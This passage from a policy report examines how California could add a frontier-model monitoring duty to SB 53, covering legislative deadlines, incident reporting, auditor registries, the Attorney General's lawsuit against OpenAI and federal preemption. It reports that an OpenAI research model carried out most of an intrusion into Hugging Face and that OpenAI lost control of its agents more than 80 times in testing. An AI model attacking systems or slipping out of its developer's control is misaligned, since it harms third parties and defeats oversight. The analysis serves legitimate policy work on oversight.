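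No legislator appears to have introduced such an amendment before the session closed, or to have announced one for 2027. Unfinished bills expired with the two-year session, so a monitoring proposal would have to start as a new bill.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2026 | Last day to pass ordinary bills in the 2025–26 session |
| 7 December 2026 | A new two-year session opens |
| 1 January 2027 | The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due, and Cal OES's annual incident summaries begin |
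| January 2027 | A new governor takes office |
| 1 January 2028 | An ordinary bill signed in 2027 takes effect, and Illinois begins to require audits |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for California's registry of AI auditors |

Newsom's second and final term ends in January, so his office's assurance that SB 53 "was designed to be updated" does not commit his successor, who would receive the bill. Mission Local reported that Wiener spent the autumn running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, so another legislator may have to carry an amendment. Bauer-Kahan is an obvious candidate because she has criticized the law's reporting thresholds and her committee has handled the state's main AI bills.

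The next governor could raise Newsom's 2024 objection to SB 1047. Newsom said the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was deployed in a high-risk environment, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A monitoring duty for frontier models would be open to the same objection because it would depend on training computation and apply before deployment. The objection is weaker after July, when a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the attacking.

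### What officials can do without a new law

The Department of Technology's review of SB 53's definitions is the next scheduled opportunity for change. But the department's mandate does not cover critical safety incidents or new duties, and its recommendations can take effect only through legislation.

Even so, the review could affect how useful a monitoring duty would be. Under the statute, the department must aim for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models at the frontier of development. In December, Anthropic disclosed that some of its frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is good evidence that the present definition doesn't do this. The definition of large developers is meant to cover "well-resourced frontier developers", so the department could recommend a test based on spending instead of revenue. It must also consult outsiders, prefer simple tests,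 and follow any federal definition that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

At the hearing on 10 August, Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. If she meant the computing threshold, a new monitoring duty with the same threshold might have applied to no company at first.

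Legislators will probably learn little about the events of 2026 from Cal OES's annual summaries, which are also due to begin on 1 January 2027. Cal OES has no obligation to include the Hugging Face intrusion, which it did not consider reportable. The summaries must also be anonymous, which will be difficult because so few companies train frontier models that a description of almost any serious incident could identify the developer. The attorney general must begin a similar annual report on whistleblowers' disclosures. That report may be more informative if employees have reported problems that their companies did not.

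Cal OES can also let developers follow a substantially equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. Cal OES could not use this power to impose monitoring, since it can only offer developers an alternative to duties they already have.

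The option could weaken a monitoring amendment placed in SB 53's section on incident reporting. A developer that follows an approved federal rule counts as complying with that whole section, to the extent that it meets the federal standard, but the test for approving the rule compares only the reporting requirements. A developer could therefore argue that following a federal rule with no monitoring requirement satisfied the monitoring duty too. The legislature could avoid this dispute by putting the duty in the section on safety frameworks, which the option does not cover.

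### The attorney general's case

Attorney General Rob Bonta has gone further than any other California official. His office had announced a formal investigation of the intrusion by early September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

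According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 had not brought this figure to light, and OpenAI had published six cases in the first batch under its own disclosure framework. The complaint's opening pages do not define a loss of control, and some of the incidents may have been minor, so the figure doesn't mean there were 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But it suggests that the state can learn much more by investigating a company than by waiting for reports under the present definition.

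Bonta says he has still not learned enough. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

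The complaint conflicts with OpenAI's published account on at least one detail. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own security tool alerted it, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face whose agents were responsible. In both accounts, OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening, so the difference matters little to the claim that its monitoring was inadequate.

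The state is asking for civil penalties and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction or a settlement could require OpenAI to monitor every test in which a model has tools. OpenAI has agreed to binding terms before. When Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, it accepted security commitments that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. That committee did not prevent the July intrusion, which is a reason to put specific monitoring terms in any new agreement.

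A court order or settlement would bind only OpenAI. Pusateri complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That objection is a good argument for a statute, which would apply the same rule to Anthropic, Google and Meta, though it is a weak defense of OpenAI's own conduct.

### Auditors and verification organizations

SB 53 gives the state no routine way to check compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The following August, seven months after the law took effect, Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the responsible committee, doubted whether any company was complying. Her doubt is evidence that she could not tell, not that companies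 were breaking the law.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that could eventually help, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which would assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Government Operations Agency must set up the registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct covered audits. Xinhua reports that both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

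If California required developers to monitor training and evaluation, the monitors, the staff who answer alerts and the records they keep would all be controls under that definition, and a registered auditor could examine them.

However, neither law appears to require a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Both regulate auditors, so another law has to require the audits. The legislature could put an annual audit in the same bill as the monitoring duty, though a duty that took effect in January 2028 could precede the registry by a year. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and a firm that audits the same developers there could probably check their California compliance in the same visit.

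The verification organizations might also judge the quality of the monitoring. An earlier version of SB 813 shows what its supporters had in mind. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a 1 July staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes two kinds of standard. A minimum standard would have established whether a system met California's legal requirements, and an advanced standard would have identified systems that substantially exceeded them. A state commission drawn from business, academia, civil society, labor and government would have written both and reviewed them every year. A developer would not have been liable merely for falling short of a standard.

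That version was a poor fit for models still in training. Under it, verification organizations would assess a model "in operation" and decide whether it needed ongoing monitoring or "other post-deployment review". Its advanced standard also had to cover risks from a model's development and whether the developer had followed its own safety protocols, so an assessor might have been able to examine earlier stages. If the final law kept this emphasis, a monitoring amendment should say explicitly that assessors can examine training and evaluation.

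The Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7, so independent checking has broad support there. Industry remains divided. According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills and said they would create a California-specific system while national and international standards were still developing. Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding technical mandates but has since moved toward stricter rules. Its June 2026 proposal, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would require developers to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models and to unredacted risk reports. The evaluators would publish their own reviews. Anthropic may therefore be more open to a monitoring duty, though it has not taken a public position on OpenAI's request.

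### The Carnegie Endowment's recommendations

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, by Ziosi and twelve other writers, gives the most detailed advice on putting SB 53 into practice. They argue that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in how the United States governs advanced AI. They recommend that California strengthen the group of organizations able to evaluate models and assess developers' claims, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

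Some of the choices they identify do not need a new statute, such as how to sort incoming incident information and how much detail to expect in a developer's framework. Both would matter under a monitoring duty. A state office that received thousands of alerts could miss the important one, as OpenAI's staff did in June, so it would need a sorting procedure in place before the first alerts arrived.

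The report by Ziosi and colleagues centers on an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. A monitoring duty would help, because the state can't receive evidence that a developer never collected. But the dilemma is also a reason not to write OpenAI's current methods into the statute, since a method such as reading a model's written reasoning could stop being informative. The legislature could instead set the result it wants and review the technical requirements every year or two.

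The report may be especially influential in Sacramento because Michael Chen, one of its writers, now works at Cal OES, the office that receives the incident reports. After finishing their work on the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, joined OpenAI. The law regulates both companies.

### Federal preemption

Congress could make all of this irrelevant by overriding (preempting) state AI laws. A Republican budget bill in 2025 would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, as described in TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force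 would have to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

No federal law now overrides SB 53. Barmann reported in November that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Newsom has also called for national rules. If Congress set only minimum requirements, California could still require more. If Congress barred states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, a California monitoring duty would be void, even if the federal law required no monitoring. If Congress did not address whether states could add their own rules, courts would decide whether a developer could obey both laws. Usually it could, because monitoring a model more closely rarely prevents a company from filing a federal report.

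In September, OpenAI's Lehane urged Congress to pass national requirements before it adjourned, and this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. An ordinary California bill could not take effect until a year after that. If Congress had acted as quickly as Lehane wanted and barred further state rules, it could have blocked the California amendment before a committee in Sacramento had heard it.
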